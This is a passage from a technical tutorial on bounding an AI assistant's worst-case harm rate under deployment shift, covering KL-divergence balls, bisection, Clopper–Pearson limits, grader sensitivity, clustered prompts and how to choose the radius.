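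The left side is zero when q = p and rises steadily to ln(1/p) as q approaches 1. For any positive radius below ln(1/p), the equation therefore has exactly one solution above p, which is the worst-case harm rate. For very small radii, it also has a solution below p, which is the lowest harm rate in the ball. A general equation solver may return this lower solution unless it is restricted to values above p.

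No algebraic rearrangement isolates q, but bisection finds it quickly. For p above 0:

1. If ρ is at least ln(1/p), return 100%.
2. Set low to p and high to 1.
3. Set q to the midpoint of low and high, and calculate the left side of the equation.
4. If the result is at most ρ, set low to q. Otherwise, set high to q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until low and high are close enough, then return high.

The procedure returns the upper end of the interval, so any remaining error makes the bound slightly too high. Each repetition halves the interval, so 40 repetitions narrow it to less than a trillionth of its original width. In the example, seven repetitions place the answer between 4.04% and 4.82%, and further repetitions converge to 4.07%.

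The reweighted evaluation looks like this:

| Items | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 27 | 30.1 | 814 | 4.07% |
| Harmless | 19,973 | 0.961 | 19,186 | 95.93% |
| Total | 20,000 | | 20,000 | 100% |

The harmful items contribute 0.0407 × ln 30.1, or about 0.139 nats, to the divergence. The harmless items contribute 0.959 × ln 0.961, or about −0.039. The sum is 0.1, as required.

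Harmful items can receive a large weight because a KL ball limits an average over all items and sets no separate limit on any one weight. If each weight were capped at exp(0.1), or about 1.105, the harm rate could rise only to 0.149%. Financial analysts call that figure the average value-at-risk, and Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that the entropic value-at-risk at the same level is never lower.

The equation can also be used to find the highest measured rate that keeps the worst-case harm rate within a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, a decision maker sets q to 5% and solves for p. Hu and Hong calculate that p must be no more than 0.27% at a radius of 0.1 nats, or 2.5% at a radius of 0.01 nats. The example's measured rate of 0.135% is below both values, which is consistent with its worst-case harm rate of 4.07% at 0.1 nats.

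### When the bound reaches 100%

As with the adversarial benchmark in the previous section, the bound is 100% once the ball is large enough to contain a distribution made up only of harmful items. This happens at a radius of ln(1/p), which in the example is ln(20,000/27), or about 6.6 nats.

In the dual, the optimal λ falls to zero at this point. The tilting formula divides by λ, so Breuer and Csiszár treat this case separately, as do Hu and Hong. Both papers show that the worst distribution is then P restricted to the items with the largest loss.

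A radius of 6.6 nats is still too small for the ball to contain every distribution over the 20,000 items. Kocuk shows that the largest possible divergence from a distribution on a finite list is the logarithm of one divided by its smallest probability. With equally probable items, that is ln 20,000, or about 9.9 nats, which is the divergence of a distribution that puts all its weight on one item. The bound becomes uninformative at a much smaller radius, because a distribution can spread all its weight over the 27 harmful items instead of putting it on one.

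An evaluation with no harmful responses gives p = 0 and a worst-case harm rate of 0% at every radius, because reweighting can't produce harm from a sample that contains none. The evaluator must therefore allow for a true harm rate above zero under P before computing the worst case.

### A common approximation that fails for rare harms

For a small radius, many analysts would use a simpler formula:

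worst-case average ≈ mean + √(2ρ × variance).

The formula mean + √(2ρ × variance) comes from expanding the entropic risk in powers of 1/λ and keeping the first two terms, which leaves mean + variance/(2λ) + λρ. This is smallest at λ = √(variance/(2ρ)), and substituting that value gives the formula. Hu and Hong show that the formula is exact for normally distributed losses, for which all later terms in the expansion are zero.

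A yes-or-no loss has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.001348 in the example. At ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.00135 + √(0.2 × 0.001348), or about 1.8%, which is less than half the exact answer. Some distributions inside the ball have harm rates above 1.8%, so this figure is not a valid upper bound.

| Radius (nats) | Exact worst case | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.190% | 0.187% |
| 0.01 | 0.93% | 0.65% |
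| 0.1 | 4.07% | 1.78% |
| 1 | 23.3% | 5.3% |
| 6.61 | 100% | 13.5% |

The approximation always errs in the unsafe direction, understating the worst-case harm rate, when p is below one half and the approximate answer is below 1 − p. It replaces the divergence on the left of the yes-or-no equation with the parabola (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The two curves have the same value and slope at q = p. But the true divergence has curvature 1/(q(1 − q)), which for q between p and 1 − p is less than the parabola's constant curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)). The true divergence therefore rises more slowly, so when the parabola reaches ρ, the true divergence is still below ρ and the opponent can raise the harm rate further. In the example, a harm rate of 1.78% needs only 0.030 of the 0.1 nats.

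The approximation is accurate when √(variance/(2ρ)) is much greater than 1. For a rare harm, ρ must therefore be far below p/2, which is about 0.0007 nats here. A radius of 0.1 is about 150 times p/2, so it is too large for the approximation, even though it is small by most standards.

The same square-root expression is the exact worst case when chi-squared divergence replaces KL divergence. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) derives it for a two-way choice between responses. For a yes-or-no harm, the approximation at a KL radius of ρ equals the worst case over a chi-squared ball of radius 2ρ. That may be a reasonable bound to publish, but the evaluator should describe it as a chi-squared bound. For a KL bound, bisection takes a fraction of a second, so there is no computational reason to use the approximation.

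### Losses with no upper limit

An evaluator might prefer to measure harm by its size, such as the money a purchasing agent loses. The dual still applies if E_P[exp(L/λ)] is finite for at least one λ. Losses that fail this condition are called *heavy-tailed*, and Hu and Hong found that their worst case is infinite at every positive radius.

A simple construction shows why. Pick a threshold M, and let s be the probability under P that the loss exceeds it. The opponent raises that probability from s to a larger value ε, keeping the relative proportions of the losses on each side of the threshold. By the yes-or-no formula, the divergence is at most ε ln(ε/s), which is less than ε ln(1/s). The opponent can therefore afford ε = ρ/ln(1/s) once M is large enough, and the average loss is then at least

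εM = ρM / ln(1/s).

If s falls exponentially as M grows, ln(1/s) grows in proportion to M and this expression stays finite. But if the probability of losing more than M dollars is 1/M² for every M above 1, the average loss is only 2 dollars, and the expression still grows without limit as M increases. At ρ = 0.1, a threshold of 1,000 dollars gives a worst-case average of at least 7 dollars, and a threshold of 1 million dollars gives at least 3,600. A smaller radius lowers the figure at each threshold but doesn't stop it from growing.

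Breuer and Csiszár prove the same result for financial portfolios. They also describe a borderline case in which the worst-case average is finite and distributions in the ball can come arbitrarily close to it, but none attains it.

An evaluator can easily miss the problem because any finite sample has a largest loss, so software that applies the dual to 20,000 recorded losses will return a finite number even if the true worst case is infinite. Hu and Hong show that balls based on total variation or Hellinger distance, two other common measures of difference, also have an infinite worst case, because each contains a smaller KL ball. They suggest limiting the likelihood ratios directly but leave the method for later work.

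A score with a fixed maximum avoids the difficulty, and so does a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent lost more than $1,000 in a run. With the yes-or-no question, however, the bound doesn't limit how far losses can exceed $1,000.

### Reweighting responses or only prompts

So far, the opponent could give extra weight to individual prompt-response pairs, including the harmful ones, which is called *response-level reweighting*. But if the model and its settings stay the same after release, users can change only which prompts it receives. Its probability of giving a harmful response to a prompt x remains h(x). *Prompt-level reweighting* therefore lets the opponent change only how often each prompt occurs.

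At the same radius, a prompt-level bound is never higher than a response-level bound. To prove it, take any distribution of prompts Q(x) whose divergence from P(x) is at most ρ. Build a distribution of prompt-response pairs by drawing the prompt from Q and the response from the unchanged model:

Q(x, y) = Q(x) P(y | x).

The likelihood ratio of each pair is Q(x)P(y | x) / (P(x)P(y | x)) = Q(x)/P(x). The distributions of pairs therefore have the same divergence as the distributions of prompts, and the harm rate is also the same. The response-level opponent can use any reweighting that the prompt-level opponent can, so the highest harm rate it can reach is at least as high as the prompt-level opponent's.

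The prompt-level bound uses the same dual with h(x) in place of the loss:

min over λ > 0 of { λ ln E_P[exp(h(x)/λ)] + λρ }.

The two bounds are equal if every prompt always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise the gap can be large, as the two explanations of the 27 harmful responses from the previous section show. At ρ = 0.1:

| | 27 prompts that always fail | 2,700 prompts that each fail 1% of the time |
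|---|---|---|
| Harm rate under P | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| Response-level worst case | 4.07% | 4.07% |
| Prompt-level worst case | 4.07% | 0.31% |

In the second case, the prompt-level opponent can raise the 2,700 risky prompts from 13.5% to 30.8% of use, but 1% of the responses to them are still harmful. The response-level opponent raises those prompts only to 16.9% of use but increases the share of harmful responses to them from 1% to 24%. The divergence between distributions of prompt-response pairs is the divergence between the prompt distributions plus the average divergence between the response distributions. For the response-level opponent, the prompts account for only 0.005 of the 0.1 nats. Its worst case therefore mostly describes a less safe model, with users behaving much as before.

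The response-level bound covers some changes that the prompt-level bound leaves out. For instance, if the developer altered the sampling settings after the test, the response-level bound would still hold as long as the combined change in prompts and responses stayed within the radius. For an evaluator who is sure that the model will stay the same, this extra protection only makes the bound higher.

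Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to reweighting everything at once. They train models on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and argue that an opponent who can reweight prompts, responses and preferences together will emphasise cases that hardly ever occur. They therefore allow only the preferences to vary, because they consider them the least reliable part of the data. An evaluator of a finished model would, by the same reasoning, allow only the prompts to vary.

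The choice can also affect comparisons between models. Hu and Hong showed that the bound preserves the ranking of models, but their result applies to response-level reweighting. Two models matching the two columns of the table would have the same measured harm rate and the same response-level bound, but their prompt-level bounds would differ by a factor of 13.

The prompt-level bound requires h(x), but the example has only one response per prompt. An estimate of h(x) from one response is either 0 or 1, so the prompt-level formula returns the response-level answer of 4.07%. Averaging several responses to each prompt lowers the result. If the harmful responses came from 2,700 prompts that each fail 1% of the time, ten responses per prompt would give about 1.0%, still ignoring sampling error in the choice of prompts. More responses would bring the result closer to 0.31%.

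The remaining excess comes from chance variation in the estimates of h(x). A prompt that fails once in ten tries gets an estimate of 10%, whatever its true rate, and the formula gives extra weight to high estimates. On average over the random responses, this variation can only raise E_P[exp(h(x)/λ)], because the exponential curves upwards. Sampling too few responses per prompt therefore tends to make the bound too high.

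## Allowing for sampling and grading error

The calculations so far treat the measured harm rate as the exact harm rate under P. This assumption fails most clearly when a test finds no harm, because the calculated worst case is then zero at every radius. Yet a system that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 10,000 has a 37% chance of giving no harmful responses in a test of 10,000 prompts, and its true worst-case harm rate at a radius of 0.1 nats is about 2.3%.

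The remedy is to compute the worst case from an upper confidence limit on the harm rate instead of the measured rate. For a test of 10,000 prompts with no harmful responses, the limit is about 0.03% and the worst case is about 2.8%.

### An upper limit first, then the worst case

The standard limit for a yes-or-no outcome is the Clopper–Pearson limit. At 95% confidence, it is the harm rate U at which an evaluation would find as few harmful responses as this one did, or fewer, only 5% of the time. When n prompts produce no harm, U solves (1 − U)^n = 0.05, so

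U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Prompts, none harmful | 95% upper limit | Worst case at 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 6.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 1.3% |

The worst-case bound falls much more slowly than the upper confidence limit on the harm rate in testing. Going from 10,000 test prompts with no harm found to a million divides the confidence limit by 100 but only halves the bound.

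With k harmful responses out of n, U is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can calculate. For the 27 harmful responses in 20,000, U is 0.186%. Putting this U into the yes-or-no formula at 0.1 nats gives a worst-case harm rate of 4.5%, compared with 4.07% from the measured rate.

Many analysts would instead add 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate. That gives 0.178% here, which is too low, and it gives zero when the sample has no harmful responses. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact binomial limit for yes-or-no losses, because it is the most precise.

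This procedure is valid because the worst case never falls when the input rate rises. For a yes-or-no loss, the average inside the dual is

E_P[exp(L/λ)] = 1 + p(exp(1/λ) − 1),

which increases with p at every λ. Every upper bound in the dual therefore increases with p, and so does the lowest of them. Write B(p) for the worst case at a fixed radius. In at least 95% of evaluations, the true rate p is no higher than U. Whenever that holds, B(p) ≤ B(U), so no distribution in the ball has a harm rate above B(U). The final bound has the same 95% confidence as the limit.

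The sampling margin has to be added before reweighting, because reweighting magnifies any error in the rate it starts from. The upper limit on the true rate is 0.186%, which is 0.051 percentage points above the measured rate. Reweighting from that limit gives a worst case of 4.5%, whereas adding 0.051 points to the 4.07% worst case computed from the measured rate gives only 4.12%.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit over repeated evaluations, not the probability that this particular limit is correct. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same limit to audit a detector of AI-written text, adds that the auditor must fix the sample size in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding prompts until the limit looks good enough needs a method designed for repeated checks.

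### One ball for sampling error, another for deployment shift

An evaluator can also derive an upper limit from a KL ball, which makes it easy to confuse sampling error with deployment shift. Write P̂ for the observed distribution of results. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of observing a rate of p̂ or lower, for p̂ below p, is at most exp(−n KL(P̂||P)). Setting this to 5% gives a ball of plausible true distributions,

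KL(P̂||P) ≤ r, with r = ln(20)/n,

and the highest harm rate in it is a valid 95% upper limit. With no harmful responses, it equals the Clopper–Pearson limit exactly. With 27 in 20,000, it is 0.21%, a little higher than the exact 0.186%.

| | Sampling error | Deployment shift |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | KL(P̂‖P) ≤ r | KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ |
| What is unknown | The reference distribution P | The deployment distribution Q |
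| What sets the radius | Sample size and confidence level | How far use may differ from the evaluation |
| Radius at 20,000 prompts | 0.00015 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Radius at 2,000,000 prompts | 0.0000015 nats | 0.1 nats |

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence determines whether the ball can include harms that the sample missed. The sampling ball can include them because it puts the observed distribution first. A deployment ball centred on the observed results puts that distribution second, which excludes any harm that wasn't observed. If a test finds no harms and the radius is 0.1 nats, the worst-case harm rate is 9.5% in the sampling ball and zero in the deployment ball.

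Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, showed that the sampling ball is in one sense the best possible. They studied estimates of an expected loss from independent samples, and required the probability that the true expected loss exceeds the estimate to fall exponentially with the sample size, at a rate of at least r, whatever the true distribution. Among estimates that depend continuously on the observed frequencies, the worst case over the ball KL(P̂||P) ≤ r is the lowest that meets this requirement, for every possible set of frequencies.

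The result relies on Sanov's theorem, by which the probability of observing frequencies P̂ when the true distribution is P shrinks roughly as exp(−T KL(P̂||P)), where T is the number of samples. A distribution more than r away would therefore produce such data with a probability of only about exp(−rT). Van Parys and colleagues also considered the ball with the arguments reversed, which was more common at the time, but objected that it may exclude many distributions that could have generated the data.

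Their r is a fixed rate of decay, and they say explicitly that their ball is not a confidence region. As the sample grows, the ball stays the same size while the probability of disappointment falls towards zero. The radius shrinks only if the evaluator holds that probability at, say, 5%. For a finite sample of size T and d possible outcomes, they bound the probability by (T + 1)^d exp(−rT). Setting this bound to 5% with two outcomes and 20,000 prompts gives a radius of 0.0011 nats and an upper limit of 0.39%, about twice the exact limit, so Clopper–Pearson is the better tool for a simple harm rate.

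The theorem also assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the future costs, so it can't justify a deployment ball. The evaluator needs both the limit U, which allows for what the sample leaves unknown about P, and the radius ρ, which allows for the difference between P and Q.

### Graded losses

Suppose the grader scores severity from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no. The evaluator then needs an upper limit on the average score, after which the yes-or-no formula still applies. On the interval from 0 to 1, an exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its ends, so

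exp(L/λ) ≤ 1 + L(exp(1/λ) − 1).

Averaging both sides gives the yes-or-no expression again, with the average score m in place of p. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) attributes this inequality to Hoeffding. Yes-or-no scores therefore have the highest worst case among all scores between 0 and 1 with the same average.

Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to an average of graded scores. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares three alternatives. Hoeffding's limit uses only the range of the scores, while the empirical Bernstein limit also uses their variance σ²:

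Hoeffding: average + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Bernstein: average + √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Here δ is the permitted probability that the limit is wrong, such as 5%. If each of the 27 harmful responses scored 0.4 and all others scored 0, the average would be 0.054% of the maximum. Hoeffding's limit would be about 1.0%. Bernstein's would be about 0.125%, because it uses the variance, which is very small when nearly all scores are zero. With Bernstein's limit, the worst case at 0.1 nats would be 4.0%.

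Kotte's third method treats the data as a series of bets against the claim that the average is at least some value. If the bettor's money grows by a factor of 1/δ, the evaluator can reject the claim. Kotte tested all three methods on 716 combinations of model, task and settings. At strict targets, Hoeffding's method certified 51 of them, Bernstein's 72 and betting 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding's method sometimes did better than Bernstein's.

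The yes-or-no formula can be loose for graded scores, because it allows all the harm to come from a few responses of maximum severity. Without sampling error, it turns the average of 0.054% into a worst case of 3.2%. If no response could score above 0.4, the actual worst case would be 0.4 × 4.07%, or 1.6%.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The Clopper–Pearson limit assumes independent prompts. If an evaluator writes 500 prompts and rewords each one 20 times, the 10,000 results may contain little more information than 500 would. In the extreme case where all versions of a prompt always get the same verdict, finding no harmful responses gives an upper limit of 0.6% instead of 0.03%, and the worst-case harm rate at 0.1 nats rises from 2.8% to 6.6%.

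Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and c is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. Kaur calculates that with clusters of 10, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9, which nearly halves the effective sample size.

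Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that estimates the effect from the scores themselves:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is the average score. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times larger on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. That increase corresponds to a design effect of about 9. On MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages, the standard error was 1.88 times larger.

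Whether repeated prompts need a correction for clustering depends on how the evaluator drew the sample, a point that *GYROval* (2026) takes from work by Abadie and colleagues. The 20,000 prompts in the example are independent draws from traffic, so a common question that appears 50 times counts as 50 observations. If the evaluator had drawn 2,000 conversations and taken ten messages from each, the messages from each conversation would form a cluster, as would ten responses to the same prompt.

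Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size straight into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula is defined for whole numbers of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which the harm probability varies from cluster to cluster. With 2,000 conversations of ten messages and a correlation of 0.1, this model gives an upper limit of about 0.21% for 27 harmful responses. The worst-case harm rate at 0.1 nats is then 4.6%, only slightly above the 4.5% for independent prompts.

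Correcting for clustering is harder when a test finds no harms. Every score is then zero, so Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero and the data contain no information about the correlation within clusters. The evaluator must assume a value for the correlation or, if the clusters are the same size, count each cluster as one observation. Even when harms do occur, the correction can be unreliable if there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

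### Harms the grader misses

Let s be the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful responses it flags, and f its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless responses it flags. The expected share of flagged responses is then

flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for p, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

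p = (flagged − f)/(s − f).

For rare harms, most grading error comes from the false-positive rate, f. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. If that share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. In the example, the same rate would produce about 20 false flags among 20,000 responses, so perhaps 7 of the 27 flags would be real.

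Subtracting f requires a very precise estimate of it. Even if the grader flagged none of 1,000 harmless responses, f could be as high as 0.3%, more than twice the flagged rate in the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that the Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals too wide to be informative even when measuring how often one model's answers beat another's, which is far from rare.

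An upper bound doesn't need f at all. False positives can only increase the number of flags, so

p ≤ flagged/s.

The evaluator can then have people recheck the flagged responses, which takes little work when there are 27 of them and may rule out many. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged on adversarial prompts, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful.

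That study can't show how many harms the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had passed. Other papers divide the number of missed harms by all the responses checked, but estimating s requires dividing by the number of harmful responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a false-negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 missed harms out of 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 of those responses were harmful, so the judge missed roughly 13% of them. *SARSteer* (2025) likewise reports 3 missed harms in 500 responses, but only 186 of those were harmful, so the judge missed 1.6% of them.

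Suppose the grader in the example catches 180 of 200 responses that people have confirmed as harmful. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with some uncertainty because the sample is small. If the evaluator allows a 2.5% chance of error in each estimate, the upper limit for the flagged rate is 0.196% and the lower limit for the sensitivity is 85%. The true harm rate is then at most 0.196%/0.85, or 0.231%, with at least 95% confidence. Starting from that limit, the worst-case harm rate within a KL divergence of 0.1 nats is 4.8%.

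Making this correction before the worst-case step matters because users may send more of the requests whose harms the grader tends to miss. The corrected rate allows for those harms, so the worst-case step can increase their weight as much as that of any others.

The 200 harmful responses must resemble the harms in the evaluation. If they all came from an earlier version of the same grader, they would leave out the kinds of harm the grader misses and make s look too high. The safest source is a random sample of unflagged responses, but rare harms take many checks to find. If people checked 1,000 of the 19,973 unflagged responses and found nothing, up to 0.3% of the rest could still be harmful. Getting that down to 0.03% would take about 10,000 checks. Dobi and colleagues reduce the number of checks needed by sampling more heavily where another model predicts a violation, then reweighting.

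Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that sensitivity measured against these labels reflects agreement with the annotators rather than with the truth.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, account for uncertainty about the grader when testing whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. They lower the maximum flagged rate that passes the test, using the estimated variances of s, f and the flagged rate. For rare harms, their formula gives almost no weight to uncertainty in s and nearly full weight to uncertainty in f. But if the calibration data contain no false positives, the estimated variance of f is zero, so the test again mistakes a clean sample for certainty that the rate is zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration group before computing their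 interval.

### Dividing the error allowance

In the grader example, a 5% allowance was split between two estimates. The same method works when the evaluator estimates the radius from data. The worst case rises with both the harm rate and the radius, so the evaluator takes an upper limit for each and puts both into the formula. The bound can fail only if at least one limit is too low, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the two error probabilities, even if both estimates come from the same data. *agent-risk* (2026) uses an equal split for two rates estimated from one log of an AI agent's activity.

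Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each estimate raises the harm rate's limit in the example from 0.186% to 0.196%. If the upper limit for the radius is 0.1 nats, the worst case is still 4.5% after rounding. The higher limit for the harm rate therefore has little effect on the worst case, but the split also requires a more cautious limit for the radius. An evaluator who also corrects for missed harms has three estimates and could give each a third of the 5%. They should choose the split before seeing the results, since picking whichever split gives the lowest bound would raise the chance of error above 5%.

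If the evaluator chooses the radius by judgement instead of estimating it, they can divide the whole 5% error probability between the harm rate and the grader. The 95% confidence then depends on the assumption that the deployment distribution lies within the chosen radius.

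## Choosing the radius

Hu and Hong doubted that any practical guideline existed for choosing the radius, except for distributions over a finite list of outcomes, where Ben-Tal and colleagues had derived confidence sets from data. They left the continuous case for later research. The exception doesn't help an evaluator much, because those confidence sets account only for sampling error.

Later theory mostly has the same gap. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that most guarantees for distributionally robust methods require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes these methods a remedy for overfitting. They also say that the radius is hard to set in a principled way without any information about the shift.

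Increasing the radius from 0.01 nats to 1 nat raises the example's worst-case harm rate from 0.93% to 23.3%. An evaluator needs a radius that the real divergence is unlikely to exceed, so an estimate of the divergence that tends to be too low is worse than one that tends to be too high.

### Estimating the divergence from two sets of prompts

An evaluator who has some deployed prompts, perhaps from a pilot, can try to estimate KL(Q||P) directly. One method is to train a classifier to distinguish deployed prompts from an equal number of evaluation prompts. If the classifier assigns a prompt probability c of coming from deployment, then c/(1 − c) estimates the prompt's likelihood ratio. The average of ln(c/(1 − c)) over held-out deployed prompts estimates the divergence.

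This estimate can be wrong in either direction, since an overconfident classifier exaggerates the likelihood ratios. Variational estimators avoid the exaggeration by using an inequality that Donsker and Varadhan proved. For any bounded function f that gives each prompt a score,

KL(Q||P) ≥ E_Q[f] − ln E_P[exp(f)].

The inequality follows from the identity behind the dual, with f in place of L/λ. The two sides are equal when f is the log-likelihood ratio, so the estimator trains a model to maximize the right side. But the result is a lower bound on the divergence, and a radius has to be an upper bound.

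Even the lower limit is hard to establish when the divergence is large. The second term averages an exponential, which can depend almost entirely on prompts too rare to appear in the sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that this problem affects every method. Suppose an evaluator knows Q exactly and has N prompts drawn from P. If P were replaced with a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1/N and from P otherwise, every prompt would have at least 1/N of its probability under Q, so the divergence of Q from the mixture would be at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of including none from Q, in which case they look exactly like draws from P.

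A method that is reliable for every pair of distributions must be reliable for the mixture too, so it can rarely return more than ln N when the prompts come from P. If the method may be wrong 1% of the time, it returns ln N or less at least 96% of the time. For 20,000 prompts, ln N is 9.9 nats, while the example's bound reaches 100% at 6.6 nats. This limit alone therefore wouldn't prevent an evaluator from discovering that the radius has to be so large that the bound is useless.

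Without further assumptions, no amount of data can establish a finite upper limit on KL(Q||P). Suppose 1 deployed prompt in 20,000 is of a kind that P never produces. KL(Q||P) is then infinite, but a sample of 20,000 deployed prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. A larger sample is less likely to miss this kind, but it cannot rule out a still rarer one, which would also make the divergence infinite.

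*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) showed that the difficulty remains with only two kinds of prompt, even if both distributions include both kinds. Following its construction, suppose one kind makes up half of deployment. The divergence is about 6.6 nats if that kind's share of P is 1 in 2 million, and about 500,000 nats if its share is exp(−1,000,000). In either case, a sample of 20,000 evaluation prompts would almost certainly contain none of this kind, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

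The KL divergence can be estimated if the evaluator assumes a maximum for the likelihood ratio, as Bu and colleagues and *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) both found. With 1,000 kinds of prompt and a maximum ratio of 10, the simpler of Bu and colleagues' two estimators needs well over 1,000 deployed prompts and well over 10,000 evaluation prompts. But free-text prompts have far more than 1,000 kinds, and the maximum ratio is an assumption about the shift. Assuming a maximum also makes the KL bound less necessary, because if no item can become more than 10 times as common, the harm rate in the example can't exceed 10 × 0.135%, or 1.35%.

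Other measures of the difference between two distributions are easier to estimate than the KL divergence, but they can't be used as the radius. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) lists several, including the overlap between short runs of words and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even when the KL divergence is infinite.

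A variational estimate can still show that a radius is too small. If it shows with high confidence that the divergence is at least 0.3 nats, a published bound with a radius of 0.1 nats doesn't cover the deployment.

### Comparing the mix of categories

Comparing how often each category of prompt occurs is much easier. Suppose the assistant in the example is now in use, and its traffic divides among the five groups as follows. The last column assumes that each group's harm rate is the same as in the evaluation.

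| Prompt group | Share of P | Share of Q | Likelihood ratio | Contribution to KL (nats) | Contribution to harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | −0.0925 | 0.004% |
| Coding | 20% | 22% | 1.10 | 0.0210 | 0.006% |
| Health and legal | 7% | 11% | 1.57 | 0.0497 | 0.055% |
| Personal crisis | 2% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.0277 | 0.080% |
| Attempted misuse | 1% | 3% | 3.00 | 0.0330 | 0.150% |
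| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.0389 | 0.295% |

The divergence between the two mixes is about 0.039 nats, with a standard error of about 0.003 nats based on 20,000 prompts from each distribution. Direct reweighting gives a harm rate of about 0.29%.

If 0.039 nats were the full divergence, the evaluator could use it as the radius and get a worst-case harm rate of 2.1%. But it is only a lower limit on the full divergence. By the *data-processing inequality*, replacing each item with a summary of it can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. For categories, the reason is visible in the formula

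KL(Q||P) = KL(Q's mix||P's mix) + Σ Q(c) × KL(Q within c||P within c),

where the sum runs over the categories c. Every term in the sum is zero or positive. The same inequality applies if an imperfect classifier assigns the categories, so long as the evaluator uses the same classifier on both sets of prompts.

The missing terms can matter more than the change in the mix. Suppose 20 of the 200 misuse prompts in the evaluation used one particular way of disguising the request, and those 20 produced 8 of the group's 10 harmful responses. After release, the disguise becomes popular and appears in 90% of misuse attempts. The divergence within that group is

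0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats.

Since the group makes up 3% of use, this adds 0.053 nats and brings the total to 0.092. The group's harm rate rises from 5% to 36%, and the overall rate from 0.29% to 1.23%. The comparison of categories would not change.

The divergence between mixes equals the full divergence only if the prompts within each category have the same distribution in deployment as in the evaluation. Direct reweighting needs a weaker assumption, that the harm rate within each category doesn't rise. An evaluator can make either assumption more plausible by using finer categories, such as one for disguised requests. McAllester and Stratos prove, for mutual information (a special case of KL divergence), that the full value is the highest that any division into categories can give. But finer categories contain fewer prompts each, and if one appears in the deployed sample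 but not in the evaluation sample, the estimated divergence is infinite. Bu and colleagues' simpler estimator avoids this by adding a fraction of a prompt to each category's count in the evaluation sample.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested whether correcting for an observed mix is enough. They used two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments, for a total of 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the data at the other, after adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education, income and politics. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals calculated as if the sites did not differ. So people with the same recorded characteristics still responded differently at different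 sites.

Jin and colleagues also tried intervals based on a KL worst case, with a radius set from data that a real analyst wouldn't have. These contained the results often enough but were much wider than necessary. The method that worked best used the observed shift in participants' characteristics to predict the size of the unobserved shift in results among similar people. Measured in standard deviations, the unobserved shift was usually no larger than the observed one. Intervals based on that rule reached 95% coverage in most cases.

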